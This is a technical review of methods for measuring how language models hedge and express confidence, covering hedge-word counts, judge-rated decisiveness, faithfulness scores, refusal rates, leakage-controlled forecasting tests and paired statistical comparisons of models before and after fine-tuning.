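The choice of list of hedge words can determine the result. Suppose a model explains a forecast before fine-tuning by writing, "The port will probably reopen in March. The union might strike again, but both sides want to sign a deal." After fine-tuning, it writes, "The port will probably reopen in March, although talks have stalled and despite a threat by the union to strike." Each version has 20 words.

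| List | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: uncertainty words such as "probably", "might" and "possibly" | 2 (10 per 100 words) | 1 (5 per 100 words) |
| Broad: the narrow list plus "although" and "despite" | 2 (10 per 100 words) | 3 (15 per 100 words) |

Fine-tuning halved the hedging counted with the narrow list but increased it by half with the broad list. Adding "but", which works much like "although", gives three hedges in each version and therefore no change. The narrow list makes more sense for a study of confidence, because "although" can introduce contrary evidence without making the main claim any less likely. Researchers should fix the list before they see the outputs, especially if they plan to compare counts of doubt words before and after changing a model's weights.

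### What word counts get wrong

Negation is the most obvious problem. "There is no doubt" contains the hedge word "doubt", and "it is not certain" contains the booster "certain". Matching whole phrases before single words fixes the common cases. Doubt attributed to someone else is harder to handle. In "Analysts call a deal unlikely, but they are wrong", the hedge belongs to the analysts, and the model's own claim is unhedged. A program can skip text inside quotation marks, but for reported speech like this, a person or a language model has to decide whose doubt it is.

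Hedge counts can include words that don't reflect the model's confidence. "Risk" in an explanation of credit risk and "uncertainty" in a text about an economic uncertainty index are part of the topic. Forecasts also contain many dates, and a program that lowercases all text will count the month of May as a hedge. Giving both versions of a model the same questions removes much of this problem, but a version that writes more about credit risk will still use "risk" more often.

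The length of an answer affects its hedging rate, even when hedges are counted per 1,000 words. One "probably" in a 20-word answer is a rate of 50 per 1,000 words. If fine-tuning makes the model add 180 words of unhedged calculation before the same sentence, the rate drops to 5, although the conclusion is just as hedged as before. Scoring the conclusion separately from the reasoning avoids this problem, as does measuring the share of claims that are hedged.

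English lists don't transfer well to other languages. Turkish, for example, can mark hearsay with a verb ending, which whole-word matching would miss. Even within English, style affects the count. The rewrites that Macharla Vasu and colleagues designed to sound like a native speaker had 2.3 hedges per 1,000 words, against 1.5 for those designed to sound non-native. (The instructions did ask for a wider range of cautious expressions in the native style, so this wasn't entirely a side effect.)

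The best general remedy is to hand-label a sample of text from both versions of the model without knowing which version wrote which text. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) uses a language model instead of a list to extract hedging phrases. In 300 samples checked by hand, 97% of the phrases the model extracted were correct, and it missed none.

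### Asking a model how sure a text sounds

A word list gives "very likely" and "conceivably" one point each, though they express very different levels of confidence. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) instead rate the *decisiveness* of each claim from 0 to 1. They define decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to the claim being true, based only on the answer. They use a language model as the reader. It extracts each claim and rates it, with a few rated examples in its prompt.

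To check the ratings, Yona and colleagues inserted phrases such as "Highly likely" into 100 answers. The average rating for each phrase generally agreed with the probabilities people had given it in a survey. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, ran a similar test on 300 answers and found a correlation of only 0.21 between the original method's ratings and the human averages. After trying several judge models and prompts, they reached 0.67, and 0.68 on 800 longer texts that people had rated directly. The 2024 test averaged the ratings for each phrase, which may have hidden much of the scatter.

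Later judges agree more closely with human ratings. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, report a correlation of 0.88 between Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings of short texts and human ratings. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the researchers' labels for 100 answers. But that test was easier, because the answers came from a model trained to use a short table of set phrases, and the researchers' labels followed the same kind of table.

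With such a range, readers can't compare decisiveness scores from studies that use different judges. A comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning needs the same judge and prompt for both versions. The judge's rating of tone also shouldn't affect its rating of quality. In the peer-review experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version of a paper higher in 40% of cases and the cautious version higher in 6%.

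### Turning phrases into probabilities

Another approach gives each phrase a number that researchers can compare with outcomes. The table in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* draws on a review of how people interpret such phrases. It puts "possible" at 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" at 0.55 to 0.70 and "very likely" at 0.80 to 0.90. A table like this doesn't cover hedges in freer wording, such as "I'd lean towards 1961, though I wouldn't bet on it".

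Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to score how confident whole sentences sound, as described in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They had four language models write answers at five levels of confidence and collected five human ratings, from 0 to 100, for each of 10,000 answers. On a test set of about 1,600 answers, the small model's typical error was 7 points, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 with the decisiveness prompt from 2024. Tao and colleagues note that the prompt's creators had checked it on only 18 phrases.

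The 7 points probably make the small model look better than it is. A model wrote each answer to convey a particular level of confidence. Tao and colleagues kept a rating only if it fell within one standard deviation of the mean for that level, which they calculated from raters who had reliably followed the instructions. This removed about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings. Some came from careless raters, but the filter also discards ratings from people who really did perceive a different level of confidence from the one the model intended. The test set is also unbalanced, with 988 answers at the moderate level and only 64 at the highest.

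Once an answer's wording has been converted to a confidence score, the usual calibration measures apply, such as expected calibration error (ECE). On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-5 mini's wording had an ECE of 0.48 when it answered normally and 0.34 when the prompt told it to hedge where uncertain.

A single number still hides disagreement between readers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore represent each statement with a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities that different readers might perceive. It has two parameters, α and β. The mean is α / (α + β), and a larger α + β means that readers agree more closely. Their score for a statement updates this curve with the truth and measures how far it moves:

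divergence = (α + β) × KL(updated curve, original curve)

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The update adds 1 to α if the statement is true and 1 to β if it is false. Suppose readers put a statement at 0.8 on average, with α = 8 and β = 2. The score is 0.12 if the statement is true and 1.80 if it is false. If readers agree much less but the mean is the same (α = 1.6, β = 0.4), the score for a false statement falls to 1.25. The penalty is therefore highest for a false claim that readers agree sounds confident. In the collection of hedging phrases, the "readers" are language models, so the spread shows how much models disagree, and people may differ more.

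### Refusals

The abstention rate is the share of responses that a judge or a phrase list labels as refusals rather than answers. Researchers can test whether refusals reflect uncertainty by including questions that have no answer. If a model refuses these no more often than it refuses answerable questions, its refusals don't reflect uncertainty.

The rate should also be reported with accuracy, because a model that refuses every question makes no errors. Yona and colleagues (2026) simulate a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by refusing, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28%.

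Refusals can also distort the other measures. In the 2024 experiments, telling models to hedge raised the refusal rate from 1% to 10%, and Yona and colleagues scored only the remaining answers. Tao and colleagues count a refusal as zero confidence when they calculate AUROC but leave it out of ECE. If fine-tuning turned a model's most hesitant answers into refusals, the hedging rate among its remaining answers would fall, even though the model had become more cautious.

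### Distance from 50% and from the base rate

For numerical forecasts, the simplest measure of hedging is the average distance from 50%:

(1/N) × Σ |p − 0.5|

A smaller distance from 0.5 suggests more hedging, but this measure works badly for rare events. In the supply-chain study, a forecaster who always gave the base rate of 0.104 would look bold, even though the forecasts would not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Measuring distance from the base rate instead of 0.5 corrects this.

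The two versions can give opposite results. Fine-tuning moved the waste forecast closer to 50%, which looks like more hedging. But it also doubled the forecast's distance from the base rate, from about 0.1 to 0.2, which looks like less hedging.

Neither distance shows whether the caution was warranted. To check, a researcher can fit Platt scaling to the resolved questions and look at the multiplier *a*. If a forecaster says 0.6 where 70% of events happen and 0.4 where 30% do, the fitted *a* is 2.1. The forecasts are too close to 0.5, and their log-odds should be about twice as large. For the overconfident model B in the previous section, *a* is 0.39. If *a* is 1 and there is no shift up or down, the forecasts need no correction of this kind.

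### Comparing the wording with the model's own uncertainty

Faithfulness began with the 2024 paper. Yona and colleagues have the model answer a question and then answer it 20 more times. Its confidence in a claim is the share of the later answers that don't contradict it. For an answer with n claims,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes "It was probably 1961" and readers rate the answer's decisiveness at 0.7. If 14 of the model's 20 later answers are compatible with 1961, its confidence is also 0.7 and the answer scores 1. Without the "probably", decisiveness would be close to 1 and the score close to 0.7. Hedging when the model's confidence is high lowers the score in the same way.

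A plain average would favor models that are nearly always consistent, because they lose little by not hedging. The main measure, cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation), so sorts answers into ten bands of confidence and gives each band equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5. Yona and colleagues give the same baseline for a model that picks its decisiveness at random, but that holds only if the model picks between total certainty and total doubt. If it picked uniformly from all levels, it would score about 0.67. A model that gave every claim a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, even though its hedges would carry no information. Because indiscriminate hedging can raise cMFG, a study should also report the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

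Most models score below that 0.75. In the 2024 experiments, five GPT and Gemini models didn't hedge at all under an ordinary prompt and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking for hedges raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges matched the models' confidence only weakly. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets and found average scores of 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best prompt for each dataset.

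Fine-tuning can do more. *Faithful uncertainty tuning*, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, samples ten answers per question and measures how far they agree. It then adds the matching phrase from the table to each answer and trains the model on the results. The score of OLMo 2 13B rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points depending on the dataset. Since 0.78 is barely above 0.75, the examples are important evidence that the hedges vary. The model answered that it was "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it answered that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. This expresses a weak guess faithfully, but most readers would take it as a denial.

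Faithfulness, unlike calibration, doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so a model that always gives the same wrong year gets a perfect score for stating it without a hedge. Hedging would lower the score, even though it would serve the reader better. Yona and colleagues (2026) call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can fix them. In practice, faithfulness and calibration are also often only weakly related. For nine of the 16 models in Liu and colleagues' study, the correlation across datasets between faithfulness (cMFG) and the calibration error (ECE) of the model's sampled confidence was between −0.25 and 0.25. For three versions of Tülu 3 8B it was around 0.5, so these models tended to be more faithful on datasets where their confidence was worse calibrated.

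The terminology doesn't help. Yeh and colleagues use "faithfulness" for their divergence score, which does depend on the truth.

Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers estimate the model's confidence. Gani and colleagues scored long chains of reasoning with three estimates: one based on token probabilities, one on token probabilities and the model's internal states, and one on repeated samples. DeepSeek-R1-8B was more faithful than QwQ-32B under the first two and slightly less faithful under the third. The estimates agree on some changes. After training on worked reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B became much less decisive on graduate-level science questions, falling from 0.80 to 0.46, while both confidence estimates used in that comparison rose slightly. The extra hesitation came from a new writing style, so counting hedges alone would have wrongly suggested that the model had become less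 confident.

### Does "probably" keep its meaning?

All these methods assume that a phrase means roughly the same thing each time. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tests this with known probabilities. Nine models were each given 100 samples from a distribution and chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty. The experiment covered 100 distributions and six topics, including cancer, floods and restaurants, with ten repetitions at each of ten randomness settings.

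The models usually repeated their choice when they saw the same input again. But they often used a stronger phrase for a lower value, especially when describing uncertainty, and changing the topic alone could change the result. Supplying the summary statistics made the topic matter less but didn't fix the ordering, so at least part of the difficulty is in choosing the words. The test is also lenient, because it checks only the order of the phrases, so a model could pass while using "likely" for 30%.

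Liu and Cohan tested whether a model uses each hedge consistently, even if its meaning is unusual. For example, "perhaps" could mean 90% confidence, as long as it always did. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they estimated the model's confidence in each sentence from repeated samples, then averaged it over the sentences containing each hedge. They used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 when the averages came from the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.29 when they came from a different one. For several models, the same hedge went with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate.

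The ranking of the hedges was more stable across datasets, but for some models this was largely because Liu and Cohan included "no hedge" as one of the markers. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 with "no hedge" and 0.27 without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. These models seem to distinguish hedged from unhedged statements fairly reliably, but not one hedge from another. The correlation for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, stayed at about 0.78.

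Human readers don't interpret a model's hedges the way the model uses them either. In the two models that Liu and Cohan show as examples, the mismatch was largest for hedges that went with high confidence. They also tested a prompt that tells models they are good at sensing their own uncertainty, which Liu and colleagues had found to improve faithfulness as people would judge it. In all four models tested, the prompt brought the average confidence behind different hedges closer together, so the choice between "probably" and "possibly" was an even weaker sign of the model's confidence.

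## How do forecasts with fixed inputs isolate the effect of a change to a model?

To find out whether fine-tuning changed a model's calibration or hedging, a researcher can run the original and fine-tuned versions with the same questions, evidence, prompts and settings, then compare their answers. These inputs must be fixed because the comparison shows the effect of fine-tuning only if nothing else differs.

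Forecasting questions suit such comparisons. On a trivia question, high confidence may just mean that the answer was in the training data. If a question concerns an event that happened after training ended, neither version can have memorized the outcome, so each must forecast from the evidence and its general habits. The outcome can also be uncertain to everyone when the forecast is made. In early December 2025, nobody knew whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by the end of February, so a probability far from both 0 and 1 could be the right answer. Researchers can later score the forecasts against what happened, without judging the model's reasoning.

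Telling a model to forget older events does not fully remove their influence on its forecasts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 questions. The models forecast much better when the outcome predated their training cutoff, and telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed only 48% of this gap. Their written reasoning rarely mentioned later events, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. The older questions weren't simply easier, because the models' relative performance depended on their cutoffs. On questions that resolved in late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose data ended in September. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions later than both cutoffs. Such an instruction could also distort a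 before-and-after comparison, because an instruction-tuned version might follow it more closely than its base model and so look less confident.

### What has to stay the same

Both versions of the model need the same question, evidence, prediction date, prompt and sampling settings, such as the maximum length and the temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is). They also need the same parser, the program that extracts the probability from the response. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) defines a complete test run as a list of such items, and also records a digital fingerprint of the prompt that its leak filter uses.

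Settings other than the one being tested can easily change by mistake. In one benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 6.31 points higher (out of 100) with high reasoning effort than with the default. But the high-effort runs also used a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7 and accessed the model through a separate route, so the extra reasoning may not explain the whole gain.

Live web search causes a more serious problem. Two versions of a model write different queries and read different pages, and even the same query can return different results a week later. If the fine-tuned version gives a more cautious forecast, it may simply have found more cautious articles. Ma and colleagues measured how much the evidence matters by having four models answer 300 questions under different search rules. The models scored 12.65 to 16.35 points higher when they could read any search result dated before the cutoff than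 when a filter also removed results that seemed to contain later information. All 27 configurations in the main benchmark fell within a range of 11.0 points, so a change in search rules can matter more than the choice of model. (The filter kept only about 40% of the results and discarded some legitimate ones, so leaked outcomes don't account for the whole difference.)

Some tests fix the archive but let the model choose what to read. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) let models look up prices, indicators and news from before each prediction date, and trained them on the task. The trained models gathered a broader range of evidence, so their higher scores may reflect better research as well as better forecasting. This is a fair test of a forecasting agent, but to study calibration alone, a researcher would give the trained and untrained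 models the same text.

### Building the test step by step

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 forecasting questions, from news articles (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*). A language model wrote up to three questions per article, each with background, a resolution date, rules for deciding the answer, and the answer. One question was who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model checked that the article settled the answer and that the question was about the future, then chose the best question from each article. These and later checks removed most of the 745,000 questions generated from about 248,000 articles. More than 40% of the chosen questions gave away the answer in their text. The second model rewrote or rejected most of these, and a simple text search removed the rest. Training a model on the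 questions without this cleaning made it worse at forecasting.

Questions written from a known outcome can also give that outcome away. In an example Paleka and colleagues give from a different dataset, the question is whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would think to ask that unless it had happened. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues avoid this problem by generating each question only from articles published before a cutoff date, and then looking for the outcome.

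The next step is to exclude evidence published after a cutoff date. *Future-as-Label* relies on publishers' timestamps and drops articles without clear ones. Chandak and colleagues use monthly snapshots of the news instead of live pages, stop a month before the resolution date, and give every model the same five passages. If a newspaper covers an event weeks after it happened, articles from before the supposed resolution date may already contain the answer. For the test questions, they therefore had a model with web search look for the earliest date on which the outcome was public. This and other checks, including a manual review, cut the test set from 1,000 questions to 302.

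The ceasefire question comes from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, where Turtel and colleagues print a complete input. It contains a prediction date of 3 December 2025 and summaries of ten articles published between 21 November and 2 December. Such summaries can contain hints. For another question, about whether India and Russia would announce a new payment system, one summary includes a remark that the article mentions no system ready for use. The summarizer evidently had access to the question. Both versions of a model would read the same remark, so the comparison stays fair, but it partly measures how strongly each version reacts to such remarks.

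The outcomes also have to be determined separately from the forecasts. In *Future-as-Label*, another language model reads later news and decides whether the event happened, without seeing the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues discard any question that it can't resolve with high confidence. Some errors will remain. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for one automatic method, and show that such errors can reward hedging under the log score. Suppose 2% of the recorded outcomes are wrong. Events with a true probability of 0.999 will then seem to happen only 97.9% of the time, and a version of the model that never goes above 0.98 will score better than one that correctly reports 0.999.

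Both versions of the model answer every question several times, because a single forecast depends partly on chance. Chandak and colleagues took three samples per question, and the scoring-rule study took five.

### How outcomes leak into a test

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* distinguishes *parametric leakage*, where the training data contain the outcome, from *feature leakage*, where the evidence given to the model contains it. Giving both versions of a model the same leaked text doesn't solve the problem. If both find the answer, both will give forecasts near 0 or 1, which will hide a real difference in hedging. If fine-tuning made one version better at finding the answer, that version will look like a better forecaster.

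A developer's stated training cutoff is not a reliable limit on how recent a model's training data is. Paleka and colleagues note that the cutoff may describe only the pretraining data, while preference data collected later can add newer information. In a before-and-after comparison, the fine-tuned version might then have been trained on information that the original lacked. The weights' release date is a safer limit. Chandak and colleagues used it for Qwen3, which has no official cutoff and gives inconsistent dates when prompted for one. They trained on events up to its release in April 2025 and tested on events from May to August.

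Even with fixed inputs, the fine-tuned version has an advantage if its training questions are about recent events. A model trained on outcomes up to April has learned some background that helps it forecast events in May. If this background explained the whole advantage, the advantage should shrink in later months. Chandak and colleagues found that all models' forecasts got worse from month to month, but the trained versions still forecast better than the originals throughout.

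A model can often recognize the period its evidence comes from even when the dates are removed. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), a model given undated economic data and headlines named the exact month 81% of the time. Further tests found no sign that the system's forecasts drew on this knowledge, so recognizing the period suggests possible leakage but doesn't prove it.

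Web search is the main source of feature leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used search engines' date filters to look for evidence on about 390 resolved questions. At least one page contained major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages, such as a database of missile launches, had changed since publication. One old article had a sidebar about a launch that happened years later. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal the answer, as when a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 without a war, which shows that there was none by 2024.

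On 93 questions for which a page had revealed the answer, almost all the apparent benefit of searching came from the leaks. GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score of 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong leaks. Filtering individual pages doesn't fully solve the problem, because search engines also rank old pages using present knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

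*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four defences against leaks: the search engine's date filter, a language model that checks the content of each result, date limits on other tools, and a block on the websites used to settle the questions. Ma and colleagues, who use two similar filters, still found later facts in 1.37% of the results. A model could read up to 20 results per attempt, so if leaks were spread evenly, about 24% of attempts with 20 results would include at least one. The true share is probably lower, since leaks tend to cluster on the same questions. An archive that nobody has updated since the prediction date is safer.

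The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher included the question in a test in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer that could have been confirmed by 2025 was "no". Paleka and colleagues found similar problems in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

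### Questions that are nearly impossible to predict

For some questions, such as whether a share price will rise tomorrow, the evidence is almost useless. Suppose half of a large set of such questions resolve as Yes, and nothing in the inputs helps predict which ones. If the original model assigns every question a 0.50 probability of Yes and the edited version assigns 0.60, better knowledge can't explain the shift, so the edited version has an *inclination* towards Yes.

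This shift barely changes the expected Brier score, which is 0.25 for the original and 0.26 for the edited version. The edited version scores better by 0.09 when the answer is Yes and worse by 0.11 when it is No, so it takes about 400 independent questions for the average difference of 0.01 to reach two standard errors. Comparing the forecasts directly is far more sensitive and doesn't require knowing the outcomes. In practice the shift would vary between questions, but even with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average shift of 0.10 would reach two standard errors after 16 questions.

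In Guo and colleagues' study, five models predicted gains on 69% to 76% of the stock tasks, while only 51% of the prices rose. These forecasts seem to show an inclination, but the tasks were easier to predict than stocks in general because the researchers had kept only those for which the evidence at the time supported what later happened. In the last test period, a simple rule based on momentum (recent price trends) scored 42.48 out of 100 on the selected tasks and 28.33 on all the candidates. To measure inclination by itself, a researcher should use the unselected tasks and confirm that both versions of the model have an AUROC near 0.5.

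A tendency to predict gains could be optimism or just a habit of agreeing with the question. Asking the question both ways helps to separate them. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 scenarios that have no real outcome and asked models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure. They calculate

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

and call a positive value optimistic. If a model gives 60% for success and 50% for failure, its Skew is +10. But Skew is simply the amount by which the two probabilities add up to more than 100. If a model raises every success by 10 points and lowers every failure by 10, it has become more optimistic, but its Skew stays the same. If it raises both by 10, it has become more inclined to say yes to anything, and its Skew rises by 20. A researcher therefore has to look at the two probabilities separately, which Cho and Koshiyama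 also report.

Near-unpredictable questions cannot show that a version hedges too much, because 0.5 is the right forecast for all of them. They also cannot show how a version behaves when the evidence is strong. An inclination that adds ten points to a forecast when the news is ambiguous may add nothing when the news is clear, and testing for this requires a second, more predictable set of questions.

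### Paired differences and clustered questions

The simplest way to compare two versions is to subtract their scores on each question and average the differences. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Surprising outcomes worsen both versions' scores, so the covariance is usually positive and much of the variation cancels in the difference between them. If each version's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across 1,000 questions, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference in mean scores is 0.005. With a separate set of 1,000 questions for each version, it would be 0.011.

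A *bootstrap* gives a confidence interval without assuming a particular distribution. A program draws questions at random with replacement until it has as many as the original set, calculates the average difference between the models' scores, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% interval. In the scoring-rule study, Turtel and colleagues used 2,000 repetitions and kept the five forecasts for each question together, since they all depend on the same outcome. The version trained with the log score had a Brier score 0.0207 lower than the original model's, with a 95% interval from 0.0116 to 0.0304.

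Drawing questions one at a time assumes that they are independent. Questions from the same week often aren't, because one piece of news can affect many of them. The *design effect* measures how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between questions in the same cluster. Suppose a test has 5,400 stock decisions in 18 weekly clusters of 300, with a within-week correlation of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.05 = 15.95, so the 5,400 decisions are equivalent to about 339 independent ones. If a model predicts gains half the time, accounting for the clusters raises the standard error of this rate from 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. A rate of 53% is then about one standard error from 50%, whereas a calculation that ignored the clusters would put it more than four away.

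For a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the differences in the two versions' scores, which may be lower because shared shocks partly cancel. The shocks don't cancel if the versions lean in different directions. For example, in a week when the whole market falls, the version more inclined to predict gains will do worse on most of the stocks.

To correct for this, researchers can draw whole weeks in the bootstrap instead of single questions. With only 18 weeks, the intervals still tend to be somewhat too narrow. As a check, researchers can calculate the average difference for each week and flip the signs of these 18 numbers in all 262,144 possible combinations. If few combinations give an overall average as large as the real one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When forecasts are made several weeks ahead, the periods they cover overlap from one week to the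 next, so the bootstrap needs blocks longer than a week.

The scoring-rule study drew its samples by question rather than by date. Its result for the log-trained version is fairly safe, because the interval would still exclude zero if clustering doubled its width. Another version, whose reward concentrated on forecasts near 0.5, improved by 0.0130, with an interval from 0.0013 to 0.0258. That interval would include zero with a design effect of only 1.3.

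A single event sometimes affects almost every question in a test. Paleka and colleagues give the example of political forecasts for 2025 made before the 2024 US election. A version of the model that confidently assumed the right winner would do well on many questions, while one that sensibly averaged over both outcomes would look too cautious. They recommend using several test periods with different prediction dates, so that one election can't determine the results in all of them.

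### Training seeds and endpoints

A bootstrap over questions or weeks can show that one fine-tuned model differs from the original. To find out whether the training method reliably causes the difference, researchers must repeat training with different *seeds*, the numbers that determine its random choices. Turtel and colleagues did three runs for each of two of their rewards. With the log score as the reward, the ECE was 0.031, 0.034 and 0.063, so the worst run had about twice the calibration error of the best. The Brier-trained model had a slightly better Brier score than the log-trained model in the main experiment, which used one run each, but the log-trained models had the better average over the three repeated runs (0.1651 against 0.1662). All six runs scored well below the original model's 0.1861. These results are therefore much stronger evidence that training helped than that either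 reward is better.

Researchers should also fix their *endpoints* in advance, meaning the main measures, the expected direction of change and the rules for excluding answers. Someone who tries several bin settings, word lists and scores will probably find a difference with at least one of them. Chandak and colleagues made their design decisions on 207 separate questions and didn't look at the test results until the end.

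A study with several endpoints can correct its p-values to allow for them. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and no corrected value may be lower than the one before it. *From language-model stock rankings to testable economic rules* (2026) applies this correction to groups of comparisons between stock rankings. In one group of nine comparisons, the correction raised a p-value of 0.118 to 1.

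### Rival explanations and how to check them

A reliable difference between two versions may still have an uninteresting cause.

| Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The changed version is more accurate, so the same confidence is better calibrated | Compare the versions at matched accuracy, or on near-unpredictable questions |
| It learned more recent facts | See whether the difference shrinks for later events |
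| The prompt or chat template differs | Run both versions with both prompts |
| The weights have a different number format | Run the unchanged model in both formats |
| More of one version's answers fail to parse | Report both failure rates and work out what the missing answers would have to be |
| The original is just noisier | Average several forecasts from the original |
| The change only shifted or stretched the probabilities | Recalibrate both versions on other questions, then compare them again |

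Base models often run without a *chat template*, the set of markers that surrounds a user's request. Other differences in the prompt can be easy to miss. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned models on the same questions but gave the tuned models an extra line of instruction. On yes-or-no questions, the base version of OLMo-7B was 21% accurate and the tuned version 65%. Some of this gain may come from the extra line. The base model's accuracy was also far below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Running both versions with and without the extra line would show how much the line contributed.

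The number format determines how precisely the computer stores each weight, for example in 16 bits or 8. Rounding changes the output probabilities slightly. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the response may then differ completely. This is a particular risk when a researcher edits a model's weights, saves the result in a new format and compares it with the original download. A good control is to load, convert and save the original in the same way without editing it. Any difference between this copy and the original comes from the procedure.

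Unparsed answers matter most when there are many of them. Cho and Koshiyama found a Skew of +1.9 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and +21.9 for the chat version, but their parser could read only about 60% of the base model's answers. The difference would disappear only if the unreadable answers had an average Skew of about +52, which is hard to believe. For Mistral-Small-24B, the Skew fell from +8.0 in the base version to +5.2 in the chat version, but only 11% of the base model's answers were readable. The difference would disappear if the rest had an average Skew of +4.9, so this comparison is very weak evidence of a change. In the scoring-rule study, every version failed to give a forecast at most 0.27% of the time. Even if every missing forecast had the worst possible Brier score, the average would rise by less than 0.003.

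*Future-as-Label* checks whether training improved forecasts merely by reducing random variation. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, taking the median of seven forecasts from the original model improved its Brier score only from 0.247 to 0.239. A single forecast from the trained model scored 0.179. Reducing random variation therefore explains little of the gain.

Recalibration shows whether fine-tuning did more than shift or stretch the model's probabilities. A researcher fits Platt scaling separately to the original and fine-tuned versions on some of the questions, then compares their corrected forecasts on the rest. If the difference between the versions disappears, fine-tuning mostly shifted or stretched the probabilities. That change still matters to people who use the uncorrected forecasts, but recalibration could have given them the same benefit without changing the weights.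 If the difference remains, the two versions distinguish likely events from unlikely ones differently.

Guo and colleagues ran a similar check on their forecasts of stock returns. The original 8-billion-parameter model predicted price movements that were much too small, so they multiplied all its forecasts by a constant. This raised its score from 24.0 to 31.6, and a separate constant for each forecasting period raised it to 34.2. The trained model scored 47.0, so rescaling accounts for less than half of the improvement.

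The check doesn't work on questions that are nearly unpredictable. Forecasts on these questions have no skill to preserve, so the fitted correction moves them all close to the base rate. This removes almost any difference between two versions of the model, including a real change in inclination.

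## Do released models hedge too much or too little when they forecast?

There is evidence that released models hedge too much in some cases and too little in others. Averages of several forecasts have often been too close to 50%, while single answers from at least one recent model were far too extreme. Some models also lean towards one outcome, which is a separate error from hedging and overconfidence. Researchers need to know the direction of the error before fine-tuning, because training a model to make bolder forecasts will help if they were too cautious but do harm if they were already too extreme.

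### The evidence for hedging

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system around GPT-4 that searched for news, made six forecasts per question and averaged them after dropping the extremes. On 914 questions from forecasting sites, its Brier score was 0.179, worse than the 0.149 of the sites' human crowds. It matched the crowd on questions where the crowd was unsure. In earlier tests it did worse where the crowd was nearly certain, because it rarely gave low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues suspected that safety training had taught the model to hedge. They reported that where the crowd was within 5 points of 0% or 100%, the system's accuracy was 7% higher but its Brier score was 0.04 worse. That pattern fits hedging but doesn't show that safety training caused it. The hedging was mild enough that standard recalibration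 didn't improve the system's scores.

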